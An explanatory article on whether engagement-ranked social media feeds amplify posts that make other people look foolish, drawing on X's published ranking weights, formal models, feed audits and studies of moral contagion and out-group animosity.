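# How engagement-ranked feeds promote posts that show other people as foolish, and what this does to beliefs about society

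## What an engagement-ranked feed is, and the claim made about it

Most large social media sites now rank posts by predicted engagement instead of showing them in chronological order. A statistical model predicts which posts each user is likely to like, answer, share or linger on, and the site puts those near the top. Critics often claim that people react strongly to other people's foolishness, so the feed shows them a lot of it, and they come to think that others are worse than they really are and that society is in decline.

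In October 2022, Daisey Beaton, a cosmetologist in Sacramento, wrote on Twitter (now X) that she and her husband took their coffee out to the garden every morning and talked for hours. Rolling Stone reported that she received hundreds of negative replies and quote-tweets (reposts with a comment added) over the next day. Strangers implied that the marriage wouldn't last, or assumed that the couple were rich and idle. Other users then mocked the critics. One of their tweets, collected by BuzzFeed, drew a lesson about society, saying that "eat the rich" used to mean that nobody should be a billionaire, and now meant that nobody above the poverty line should be happy having coffee in a garden.

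That tweet was presumably exaggerated for effect, but the inference behind it is recognisable. A few hundred people had been sour to a stranger, many others saw them because users were mocking them, and at least one onlooker described the result as a shift in what a whole political attitude had come to mean. Twitter users called the target of such hostility the "main character" of the day. VICE's *You Can Now Become Twitter's Main Character for Literally Anything* lists several more from about the same week, including a professor whom someone accused of using books as props after he tweeted about giving them to students. None of these accounts separates the effect of Twitter's ranking from that of ordinary retweeting, so they illustrate the claim without testing it.

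### From newest-first lists to predicted reactions

In the 2000s, Facebook and Twitter users mostly saw what the accounts they followed had written, and neither site had a button for passing on someone else's post. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2022), in *Why the Past 10 Years of American Life Have Been Uniquely Stupid*, dates the change to 2009, when Facebook added the "like" button and Twitter added the "retweet" button. Facebook followed with "share", which reached smartphones in 2012. Retweet and share let a post spread from stranger to stranger without a ranking model, so even a strictly newest-first feed can be full of viral posts.

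The buttons also produced data on what people reacted to. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), written by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how Facebook used such data. In 2010 the company ordered posts with a hand-written formula called EdgeRank, which favoured recent posts, posts from people the user was close to, and types of post, such as photos, that engineers expected to do well. Machine learning soon replaced it. From 2018 the system predicted how likely each user was to like, comment on or reshare each post, multiplied each probability by a weight that Facebook's staff had chosen, and added up the results.

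Facebook has changed how it ranks posts several times, so a finding about its algorithm is about the version in use at the time. In 2018 its stated aim was to show more from friends and family and less from media and brands, but a reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. In 2019 the company found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. In 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects this made things worse in a different way, because divisive posts reliably attract comments. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that in 2021 Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts.

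Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016. Instagram introduced one around the same time because people were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds, its head, Adam Mosseri, wrote in *Shedding More Light on How Instagram Works* (2021). TikTok, launched in 2016, went further and gave followed accounts only a minor role. X has since begun ranking even its "Following" tab by predicted engagement, using its AI model Grok. At the time, Social Media Today reported that users could still switch to a chronological view.

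In September 2026 Australia was consulting on rules that would make platforms offer a chronological feed. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, describes this as a possible trial balloon for other countries. Mosseri, the head of Instagram, objected that engagement on Instagram can fall by half on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*. Mosseri has an interest in the outcome, but the drop in engagement, at least, is easy to believe because the ranking is designed to raise engagement.

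### Engagement, amplification and the choice of baseline

Engagement means recorded reactions to a post, such as likes, replies, reposts, clicks and time spent on it. An engagement-ranked feed orders posts by how strongly a model predicts the user will react to each one. Companies also care about other things, such as whether people will still be using the app next year, but they have no good way to trace that outcome to a single post. Likes and replies arrive within seconds and can be linked to a particular post, so companies train the model to predict them.

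The record of a user's engagement doesn't include the motive, so a reply calling someone an idiot still counts as a reply. Elon Musk, who owns X, acknowledged this problem in September 2024. X's system treated forwarding a post to friends as a strong sign of liking it, and if the user had forwarded it out of outrage, Musk wrote, "we are currently not smart enough to realise that" (NDTV, *Elon Musk Reveals How X Algorithm Works*). Companies can try to correct for this. Mosseri has said that replies to obvious bait on Threads, Meta's rival to X, should not help a post, but MediaPost's *Threads Has An 'Engagement-Bait' Problem* describes such posts spreading there anyway.

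The predictions are not very precise. Narayanan notes that on most platforms users engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and that even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. The models are much better at finding posts that will provoke a reaction from many people. A stranger's absurd opinion seems well suited to that, since people can react to it without knowing the stranger or sharing a hobby with them.

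Amplification is how much more common or prominent a kind of post is in the ranked feed than in a stated baseline. The usual baseline is a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023) made this comparison on Twitter and found that the tweets selected by its ranking expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility to the out-group than those in the chronological feed. An out-group is the people a user sees as belonging to an opposing side, most often the other political party. The result is therefore about partisan hostility, which a tweet can express without making anyone look foolish.

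In another essay for the Knight Institute, *An Introduction to My Project*, Narayanan argues that no neutral feed exists to serve as a baseline and that the right definition of amplification depends on the question being asked. A chronological feed still favours accounts that already have a large following, and it still carries whatever those accounts repost. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* also mentions two studies in which the chronological feed had more low-quality content than the ranked one. These go against the usual pattern, and in both cases the platform had also built measures of quality into its ranking.

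Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one shows what ranking adds, but not how either feed compares with the population, most of whom may never post about politics, or at all. If the accounts a user follows already regularly share posts that make people look foolish, the user's impression of people in general would be inaccurate even if ranking added nothing.

### Posts that show others as foolish

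The posts discussed here show another person's error, absurd opinion or bad conduct so that viewers can mock, correct or condemn it. Whether a post counts depends as much on how someone uses the material as on what it contains. For example, a 23-year-old product manager at Meta posted a video of a fairly dull working day to TikTok. A meme account reposted it with a caption about Meta's shareholders being "in shambles". According to VICE, viewers then began to treat an ordinary day at the office as evidence that something was wrong with her and the company.

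Some of the foolishness on display is an act. Oxford University Press chose "rage bait" as its word of the year for 2025, and its announcement, *The Oxford Word of the Year 2025 is rage bait*, defines the term as content deliberately designed to provoke anger, typically to raise traffic or engagement. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried the method on Threads by posting questions meant to provoke as many responses as possible, and one of them drew over 3,000 replies, according to Social Media Today. Beaton, by contrast, meant what she wrote, but a sincere post and a bait post can look the same on the screen. A viewer who wants to learn what people are like should treat them very differently, because a bait post is mostly evidence about what gets replies.

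False news is a different problem. It leads people to believe something untrue about the world, whereas someone looking at a genuine foolish post can be right that the stranger exists and wrote it, and wrong only about how many such strangers there are. Fact-checking the post won't correct that mistake. The two problems overlap when the foolish person is invented. During the 2025 US government shutdown, AI-generated videos showed supposed recipients of SNAP, the federal food assistance programme, complaining about their lost benefits. KFF's *Fake AI-Generated Videos Perpetuate Stereotypes About SNAP Recipients* documents that several gathered millions of views within days. TheWrap's *Fox News Digital Falls for AI Videos of Fake SNAP Beneficiaries' Complaints* describes how Fox News Digital reported some of the videos as real and then rewrote the story.

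Insults aimed at the reader are another separate case, because the claim is about what spectators come to believe. Beaton was the target of the replies she received, and any harm they did was to her. The people who later shared those replies were spectators.

This worry also differs from the older one that feeds show people only views they agree with. Here the user constantly sees the other side in its least flattering examples, often because an ally has reposted them. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their personal values, then compared each user's "For You" feed, which X ranks, with their "Following" feed. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be amplified than posts that fitted them. This counts against the idea that feeds show people only what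 they agree with. It is not direct evidence about foolishness, because the researchers scored posts on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism.

### Three links that can break separately

The claim joins three statements, and evidence for one of them is often presented as if it covered the rest.

The selection link is the claim that engagement ranking makes posts that show others as foolish or outrageous more common in the feed than they would otherwise be. For this to hold, people must react to such posts more than to others, and the ranking must favor posts that get more reactions. Researchers have studied moral outrage more than any other reaction. Moral outrage is anger at someone believed to have broken a moral rule, often with a wish to see them blamed.

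The typical-person link is the claim that users who see these posts overestimate how many people are like the ones shown. Psychologists call the general error norm misperception, which means being wrong about what other people do or approve of. Many political studies instead measure affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Those feelings can change while a person's estimate of how many people are like those in the posts stays the same.

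The social-change link is about time: users conclude that people are getting worse, when they aren't, or not by as much.

The claim is that two habits of judgement lead users who see these posts to form beliefs about society. One is the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. A stranger's angry post about garden coffee is easier to recall than the forty unremarkable posts around it.

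The other is selection neglect, treating a filtered set of examples as a random sample. It doesn't depend on memory. A user who kept an exact tally of everything in the feed would still draw the wrong conclusion if they ignored the fact that a model had selected the posts.

The selection link can hold while the typical-person link fails. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of all posts are absurd, and that the ranking makes an absurd post five times as likely to appear as an ordinary one. Absurd posts then fill about 9% of the feed (0.10 out of 1.08), so the selection link holds. A user who doesn't account for the selection will believe that about 9% of all posts are absurd. A user who knows roughly how strong the filter is can correct for it and estimate the true share at about 2%, so the typical-person link fails for that user. It can also fail without any such calculation. Beaton saw more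 of the abuse than almost anyone, but she told Rolling Stone that in the end kindness had drowned out the negativity.

A user who believes the 9% figure may still not believe in decline, because they may think people were always this foolish. To believe in decline, they must also think the figure used to be lower. The history above could explain how some users form that belief. A person who saw 2% on a newest-first feed in 2008 and sees 9% on a ranked feed today may mistake a change in sorting for a change in the public. A person who joined after the switch has only ever seen 9%, so their belief in a better past would have to come from somewhere else. People can also come to believe in decline without using feeds, so finding that they wrongly believe in it would not show that ranking caused the belief.

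Haidt's essay shows why the links need separate handling. He argues that the new buttons and the ranking built on them rewarded outrage and eroded trust in institutions, making American public life worse. To the extent that he is right, a user who senses decline is noticing something real. But he also cites work by the political scientists Alexander Bor and Michael Bang Petersen, who found across eight studies that being online let a small number of aggressive people reach many more others, without making most people more hostile. That fits the typical-person link rather well, since a viewer could mistake this visible minority for the majority.

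Researchers have rarely measured whether posts make people look foolish. They have mostly scored posts for outrage, toxicity or hostility to an out-group, and it is a matter of judgement how far those results apply to posts that make people look foolish. Different kinds of evidence can also test different steps in the claimed chain from feed ranking to beliefs about society.

| Kind of evidence | What researchers do | Link it can test |
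| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal models and published code | Work out which posts a scoring rule would favour | Selection, in principle |
| Engagement records | Count which posts draw likes, replies and shares | Selection, but only the part about people's reactions |
| Audits | Compare ranked and chronological feeds for the same users | Selection |
| Field experiments | Change real users' feeds and question them afterwards | Selection and typical person; social change if they ask about it |
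| Laboratory experiments | Show people samples with a known skew and ask for estimates | Typical person |
| Surveys | Compare beliefs about others with what those others report | Typical person: the size of the error, not its cause |
| Long-run data | Set beliefs about decline beside measured trends, including from before ranked feeds | Social change: whether the belief is wrong, and whether it is new |

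## What ranking code and formal models predict

X publishes much of the code behind its "For You" feed, which ranks posts using predicted reactions. The code has no rule about posts that show other people as foolish, so whether it favours them depends on which reactions X's model expects them to get and how much each reaction counts.

### How X scores a post

According to the documentation that X (2026) released in May, when a user opens the feed, the system loads their recent likes, replies and other actions, and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from followed accounts, and another, called Phoenix, searches posts from the whole site. Phoenix represents the user and every post as lists of numbers, and retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's.

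Next the system discards duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. A transformer (the type of neural network behind most chatbots), adapted from X's AI model Grok, then estimates the probability that the user will like each remaining post, reply to it, repost it, quote it, click on it, and so on. It also estimates the probability that the user will mark the post "not interested", mute or block its author, or report it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code as of August, counts about sixty predictions per post.

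As in Facebook's system from 2018, the score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

X's ranking code gives positive weights to likes, replies and shares, and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports, so a post that the user would probably report ranks lower. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most hand-written rules, and relies on the model to learn from past engagement. Users' past replies to absurd posts are therefore enough for the feed to favour such posts, even if nobody at X prefers them.

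The model scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so this step can't limit the overall share of absurd posts. Some later steps adjust the mix. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75. This makes it a little harder for any stranger's post to reach the feed, whether or not it is absurd. The code also reduces the score of each further post by the same author, penalises posts that closely resemble one another, and ranks posts whose negative predictions outweigh the positive ones below all the rest. The system then picks 50 posts, more than the 35 it shows, because separate checks for spam, violence and rule-breaking will remove some of them.

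### What a reply is worth

Twitter first published its ranking code on 31 March 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* describes it as a standard engagement-prediction system, like those most major platforms use. Within days, Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (2023) reported that a like counted half as much as a retweet and a reply counted 27 times as much as a retweet.

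The second figure doesn't match the documentation Twitter had online in April. In the copy reproduced by the software vendor PostEverywhere, a like counted 0.5, a retweet 1 and a reply 13.5, so a reply was worth 27 likes but only 13.5 retweets. A reply that the post's author then engaged with counted 75, more than any other action. Messing may have relied on an earlier version, since Twitter updated the file after the release, or someone may have confused likes with retweets. Dataconomy was still repeating the 27-retweet figure in 2026.

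X released the code for its new Grok-based system on 19 January 2026 but left out the weights, citing "security reasons" (PPC Land, *X exposes algorithm secrets*, 2026). The May update didn't include them either. Roberg (*xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, 2026) found that the code referred to more than sixty named values missing from the release, including the weights for likes and reports.

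Antipov's (2026) *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like") reports that X's working weights came out on 13 August. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, quoting TechCrunch, puts the new codebase at 10 to 15 times the size of the old one. In this version, a like counts 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. Each second the model predicts the user will spend on the post adds 0.004.

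X keeps adjusting these weights. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, when a like had a weight of 0.708.

Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one particular viewer will take an action, not the number of people who already have. After the August release, many users wrongly repeated that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. Rare actions need large weights, or their tiny probabilities would hardly affect the score. Twitter gave a similar explanation in its 2023 documentation, saying that it had originally set the weights so that each action contributed about equally on average, and had since adjusted them to improve its metrics.

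If every action contributes about equally to a post's score on average, a post does best by greatly exceeding the normal rate for one of them. For example, a post with ten times the usual chance of a reply gains more than a post with twice the usual chance of a like.

### A sensible post against an absurd one

An example with invented numbers shows how this could favour an absurd post. Suppose the formula counts only likes, with a weight of 1, and replies, with a weight of 10. A sensible post with a 5% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.002 = 0.07. An absurd post with a 1% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 1 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.21, so it ranks higher even though the user is only a fifth as likely to like it.

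With these probabilities, the two posts score equally when a reply counts about 2.2 times as much as a like. A reply counted 27 times as much as a like on Twitter in 2023 and 10 times as much on X in August 2026, so the absurd post would rank higher under both.

| Weights | Like | Reply | Score of sensible post | Score of absurd post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented | 1 | 10 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
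| Twitter, April 2023 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 0.052 | 0.275 |
| X, August 2026 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.035 | 0.105 |

Small differences in negative reactions could reverse the result. Under the August weights, the absurd post leads by 0.07 and "not interested" counts −43.2, so the lead disappears if the user is 0.16 percentage points more likely to mark the absurd post that way. For reports, a difference of 0.03 percentage points is enough.

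The formula therefore rewards annoying posts only if users will scold, correct or share them without wanting to stop seeing similar ones. A stranger's silly opinion probably fits that description better than a video of someone being cruel, which many viewers would report or hide. If so, the formula may favor posts that show others as foolish over the most offensive material, although nothing in the code confirms that users react this way.

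X has also begun to write corrections for some of this. Mick found that the December code can label posts that push people to reply. According to X's description, predicted replies to a labelled post don't count towards its ranking. One switch is missing from the public code, so Mick couldn't confirm that the change is live. Mick also describes a penalty, not yet switched on, for what X calls "negativity". It would cut a post's score by 70% if the post comes from an account the user doesn't follow and either its reposts exceed 7% of its likes or an unusually large number of people click its link. Because the reply label is aimed at bait, a sincere post with no request for replies, such as Beaton's about coffee in the garden, would presumably keep its reply points.

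### Rare posts in a very large pool

A modest preference for egregious posts can noticeably change a feed. If 1% of posts are egregious, and the ranking is ten times as likely to show each of them as an ordinary post, they fill 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.99) of the feed, or about 9%. Someone who scrolls through 200 posts a day would see about 18 egregious ones instead of 2.

More generally, if a share p of posts is egregious and the ranking favours each by a factor k, they make up kp / (1 − p + kp) of the feed. A share of 2% and a factor of five also give about 9%, so readers can't infer the true share of egregious posts from their share of the feed alone.

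The most egregious post in a larger pool also tends to be more extreme, even if the average post is the same. If the egregiousness of posts follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the most extreme of 1,000 random draws will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the most extreme of a million about 4.9. Likewise, if men's heights have a standard deviation of 7 cm, the tallest of 1,000 men would be about 23 cm above average, and the tallest of a million about 34 cm.

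A newest-first feed of a few hundred accounts draws mostly on a small pool of posts. Retweets widened that pool, and Phoenix searches the whole site. As the pool grew, the worst post a long-time user saw could have become steadily worse even if the public stayed the same. This is another way a change in sorting can look like social decline.

The calculation shows the direction of the effect better than its size, because it relies on two assumptions. The first is that behaviour follows a bell curve, so the worst case grows more and more slowly as the number of draws rises. Even in a billion draws, the most extreme is typically only about 6.1 standard deviations above the mean. If very bad behaviour is more common than a bell curve implies, the worst case would grow faster. The second is that the system finds the most egregious post in the pool, whereas Phoenix retrieves posts that each user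 seems likely to react to, and only a few thousand posts in all reach the scoring stage.

The essayist Gwern Branwen applies similar reasoning to news in *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*. Littlewood's law holds that each person should expect a one-in-a-million event about once a month, because someone who is alert for eight hours a day and notices one event per second gets through a million events in 35 days. Eight billion people would then have about eight billion such events a month, enough for the media to fill every day with true stories of things that almost never happen. Gwern argues that as the population and the media grow, these stories become worse evidence about the world in general, because the rarest ones increasingly come from unusual causes such as hoaxes and mental illness.

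Even hundreds of foolish posts don't show how common foolishness is. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander explains why in *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015), building on an argument by Alyssa Vance. China has over a billion people. If one in a thousand is a robber, someone who dislikes the Chinese can produce a million true examples of Chinese robbers without showing that Chinese people rob more than anyone else. Alexander makes the same point with stories about cardiologists who behaved terribly. To judge cardiologists as a group from these stories, a reader would need to know how many cardiologists there are and how often other people do the same things.

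A feed rarely provides either number, but it can supply new examples every day. Both essays are about what a careful reader should conclude. Neither is evidence that users actually draw the wrong conclusion, since a user may see a hundred foolish posts and conclude only that the internet has a lot of people on it.

### When users and rankings influence each other

The calculations so far treat people's reactions as fixed. In practice, a ranking changes what people see, and therefore what they can react to. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) models this loop mathematically.

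In the model, users want to learn about an unknown quantity, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Each user starts with an opinion, and each news item takes a position. The opinions and positions are both normally distributed around the truth. Before clicking, a user can see which side an item is on but not how extreme it is. Most users prefer to click on items from their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on items near the top of the list.

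After clicking on an item, a user may "highlight" it, which stands for liking or sharing it. Users highlight only items within half a standard deviation of their own opinion, and those with more extreme opinions do it more often. In the simplest version of the formula, the probability that a user is willing to highlight is zero for someone exactly in the middle, 39% for someone one standard deviation from the middle, and 86% for someone two standard deviations out.

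A click adds 1 to an item's popularity, and a highlight adds a further amount called η (eta). The platform puts the most popular items at the top, and the next user chooses from the new list. In the long run, the number of clicks that go to items at position y is roughly proportional to

(1 + η · μ(y)) · f(y)

Here f(y) is how common items at that position are, and μ(y) is how many highlights such an item tends to get when people click on it. If η is zero, only f(y) matters and clicks cluster around the truth. As η grows, highlights matter more, and most of them come from people away from the middle, so the clicks split into two humps, one on each side. In one simulation, raising η from 0 to 100 widened the gap between what the two sides read, from 1.8 to 2.8, and increased the average distance between what people read and the truth, from 2.4 to 3.6. Total engagement also rose, so a platform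 designed only to maximize engagement would use a high η.

In the model, a high η also makes a left-leaning user who clicks on something from the right more likely to land on something extreme. Germano and colleagues suggest that users would get an exaggerated impression of both sides. They don't model how people form such impressions, so this is a conjecture about what users infer about the typical person.

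Much of the result follows from the assumption that people with extreme views highlight more. For politics, the evidence for this is reasonably good. Germano and colleagues cite a study of over 10 million Facebook users in which shares of political and other hard news came disproportionately from the two ideological extremes, while shares of sport and entertainment didn't.

The researchers also checked the prediction against surveys from Italy and the United States. After Facebook gave more weight to shares and reactions in 2018, people who relied on the internet, and Facebook in particular, for political information became more extreme and more hostile to the other side, compared with people who did not. But the two groups had chosen their own news sources, and something else that affected internet users after 2018 could explain part of the difference.

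The model covers extreme and inaccurate content, but nobody in it reacts to an item out of contempt. Adding mockery would probably strengthen the pull towards the extremes, because extreme items are far from most readers' opinions and more readers would object to them. The right-wing items that do well in the model are those that committed right-wingers endorse, but with mockery they would also include the ones that left-wingers find most ridiculous.

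### The same loop with real participants

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026), which Germano and Gómez co-wrote, tests a version of the model on people. The researchers first showed 432 Americans lists of ten articles in random order. Each list covered a single news event, with articles from outlets across the political spectrum. Participants picked one article to read and said whether they would like or share it on social media.

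Participants clicked somewhat more on articles near the top, and more on articles that matched their own politics. About 50% of those on the far left and 47% of those on the far right said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of moderates and centrists. This supports the assumption in the original model, at least for the four subjects tested: gender policy, vaccination, immigration and climate change.

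In a second experiment, with 1,534 people, each person's choices changed the order of the list for later participants. One version of the ranking counted only clicks and showed everyone the same list. The other gave an article 100 extra points for each like or share, and kept separate lists for left, centre and right. Under the second version, left- and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and 15–20% less on centrist ones. Centrists' choices didn't change significantly.

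These figures come from only three lists for each subject and type of ranking, and the clicks within a list depend on one another. The increase in extreme reading wasn't statistically significant for climate change, and the gap between left and right didn't widen for gender policy. The second version introduced personalization and the reward for likes at the same time. Personalization had the larger effect in the team's simulations, so the 20% should not be attributed entirely to engagement weights. The label "extreme" applies to outlets, including those that the news site Ground News rates simply as "left" or "right".

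The rankings partly contradict the claim that feeds promote posts that make opponents look foolish, because personalization ranked each side's most extreme articles lower for people on the other side. Extreme-right articles had an average position of 7.7 out of 10 on the list that everyone shared, and fell to 8.7 on the personalized list for left-leaning participants. Extreme-left articles fell from 6.0 to 7.7 on the list for right-leaning participants.

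This probably has to do with participants being able to like or share an article but not reply to it, quote it or make fun of it. On X, where angry replies count too, the model can learn to show left-leaning users more of the right-wing posts they often criticize. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a ranking based on active users' habits can give everyone on their side a more extreme list, but it provides little evidence about feeds that also count replies.

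### A simulation with no ranking model

In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg of the University of Amsterdam asked how much of the problem would remain on a much simpler platform. They built a simulated site where a large language model played the users, each with a persona based on American election survey data. The users could post, repost and follow one another. The site had no model to predict what each user would react to, but posts with many reposts reached more users.

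A few accounts still collected most of the followers and reposts. Users mainly followed people on their own side, and more partisan users got somewhat more attention than the rest. This is probably because a repost shows an account to strangers, some of whom follow it, so its next post starts with a larger audience.

Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes to the site, and most helped only a little. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but increased the advantage of extreme content. An algorithm that promoted posts with appeal across party lines weakened the link between partisanship and attention, but concentrated attention on fewer accounts.

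If this is right, removing engagement ranking wouldn't remove the distortion, though a ranking model could still add to what reposts and follows have already produced. A repost works much like a highlight in Germano and colleagues' model, and in both cases the most active users decide what everyone else sees.

The simulated users are the weak point. A language model learns how partisans behave online partly from text written on sites with ranked feeds. It may reproduce behaviour that those feeds encouraged, or a caricature of it, in which case ranking would still influence the simulation. The finding that reposts concentrate attention seems more reliable than the finding about extreme content, because it depends less on how realistically the simulated users talk.

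### Why the code can't settle the question

X has published its ranking weights, but not the probabilities they multiply. The May release included a small two-layer trained model that outsiders can run. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous inventory of the August release, lists what X withheld, including the live model's trained parameters, the instructions for X's AI content checks and several cut-off values. The result in the worked example depended on a 2% chance of a reply and a tiny chance of "not interested", and nobody outside X can calculate either probability for a real post.

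Ranking code revealed more when engineers wrote more of the rules by hand. The computer scientist John Thickstun told a reporter, in remarks that Dataconomy quotes, that decisions are moving into neural networks that even the companies' own engineers don't fully understand. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the social scientist Gregor Wiedemann goes further, arguing that X's model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. That is a reasonable prediction about a model trained on engagement, but the January code Wiedemann was discussing can't confirm it.

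Outsiders also can't check that the published code is what X runs, and a reading of it goes out of date quickly. The December update alone changed 211 files, by Mick's count. Even a complete and current copy would have limits, because what users see also depends on their history and on what other people post, as Messing pointed out about the 2023 release. Someone with all the code, parameters and data would probably still have to audit the system to find out what it shows people.

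## What people react to, and what gets posted as a result

X's published weights don't show how likely people are to react to a particular kind of post, but researchers can study this by collecting posts and counting the reactions to each one. Most of these studies are about moral language or hostility to an out-group. A few are about people who share a post to criticise it, which is closer to the subject of posts that make others look foolish.

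### Posts about the other side

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) examines 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets by American news outlets and members of Congress, mostly from 2016 to 2020. The researchers counted how often each post named the poster's own political side or the other one, using lists of words that included the names of famous politicians and of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, and labels such as "leftist" and "right-wing". They then estimated how the number of shares changed with each extra word from these lists, controlling for the account's number of followers and for links, photos and videos.

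Each additional word about the opposing political side was associated with 67% more shares or retweets, while words about the author's own side made no significant difference overall. Among posts that mentioned only one side, users shared those about the opposing side about twice as often. The effect was larger for posts by politicians (99% per word) than for posts by news outlets (41%), and it was similar on the left and the right. Mentions of Donald Trump don't explain the effect, because general political labels had a slightly larger effect than the names of famous politicians.

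However, a post can mention the out-group without attacking it. One of the most shared posts from a liberal outlet just announced that Trump had been impeached. Other widely shared posts made the out-group look foolish. A conservative outlet's tweet that "Every American needs to see Joe Biden's latest brain freeze" got 15,354 retweets, and a Facebook post about an antifa protester whose attempted punch went badly got 71,482 shares.

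Facebook's reaction buttons give some idea of how much of this is mockery. The table shows the factor by which each reaction rose with one extra out-group word in a post.

| News outlets on Facebook | Shares | "Angry" | "Haha" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberal | 1.57 | 3.33 | 2.92 |
| Conservative | 1.35 | 1.83 | 2.47 |

On conservative outlets' posts, "haha" reactions rose more than angry ones, so part of the appeal is probably amusement at the other side. But some "haha" reactions could also have come from opponents who found the outlet itself ridiculous, and Rathje and colleagues had no data on who was reacting.

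The preference also changes with events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* examines posts by partisan accounts around two events in July 2024, the attempt to assassinate Trump and Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. Hostility to the out-group was ordinarily the strongest predictor of engagement for both parties, but expressions of solidarity became much better predictors immediately after each event. If people's preferences can change this quickly, an engagement-ranked feed may be much less hostile in some weeks than in others.

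People do not necessarily approve of the posts they react to. Rathje and colleagues cite a New York Times report on Facebook's internal research, which found that posts users rated "bad for the world" got more engagement. The company tested a version of the feed that ranked such posts lower. Engagement fell, and Facebook decided not to adopt that version.

### Moral and emotional words

Earlier research had focused on how posts were worded. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, studied 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used one dictionary of moral words and another of emotional words, and counted any word in both, such as "hate", as moral-emotional. On average, each moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with 20% more retweets. Words that were only moral made little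 difference.

The study measured moral feeling in general, including approval, though people often cite it as evidence that outrage spreads. In the tweets about same-sex marriage, positive moral-emotional words from its dictionary were associated with 92% more retweets and negative ones with 13% fewer, at a time when many users were celebrating under the hashtag #lovewins. In the tweets about climate change, only the negative words had a clear effect.

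In *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) reproduced the result from the original data and then tried the same method on six other sets of tweets. Moral-emotional words predicted more retweets in only two sets, those about COVID-19 and the Mueller investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 US election. They predicted fewer retweets in the set about the #MeToo movement. When the researchers controlled for the same variables as the original study, such as the tweet author's number of followers, the COVID-19 effect disappeared.

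Burton and colleagues then counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet. Tweets with more of these letters tended to get more retweets in four of the six sets, and in five the letter count predicted retweets better than the count of moral-emotional words alone. They used this deliberately meaningless measure to argue that a large collection of tweets contains many accidental correlations, which the usual statistical checks don't reliably remove. A longer tweet, for instance, tends to have more of every letter and more room for moral words.

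The original team has responded mainly with more data. According to Hendrix (2021), in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*, William Brady and Jay Van Bavel had already announced a meta-analysis (a pooled estimate from many studies) in April 2021. The published version, *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), pools 27 studies from five laboratories and finds that each moral-emotional word was associated with 12% more sharing. A new replication in the same paper, planned in advance and covering 849,266 messages, found 15%.

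This largely answers the complaint that the effect appears only in the original data, although the effect is smaller than the first study suggested. It answers the problem of the letters less well, because averaging many correlations doesn't reveal what causes them. Burton and colleagues also warned that planning an analysis in advance wouldn't solve the problem, since a researcher can commit to one of many defensible analyses and still get an accidental result.

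A third group, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025), is re-examining all nine sets of tweets. *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data* replaces the dictionary with a language model that judges whether tweets have moral content. Moral content predicted significantly more retweets in seven of the nine sets, and in several it went with two or three times as many. These figures probably compare whole tweets with and without moral content, so they can't be set directly against the 12%, which is for one extra word. The work is still in progress, and the model agreed with human judges only 72% of the time on a yes-or-no question.

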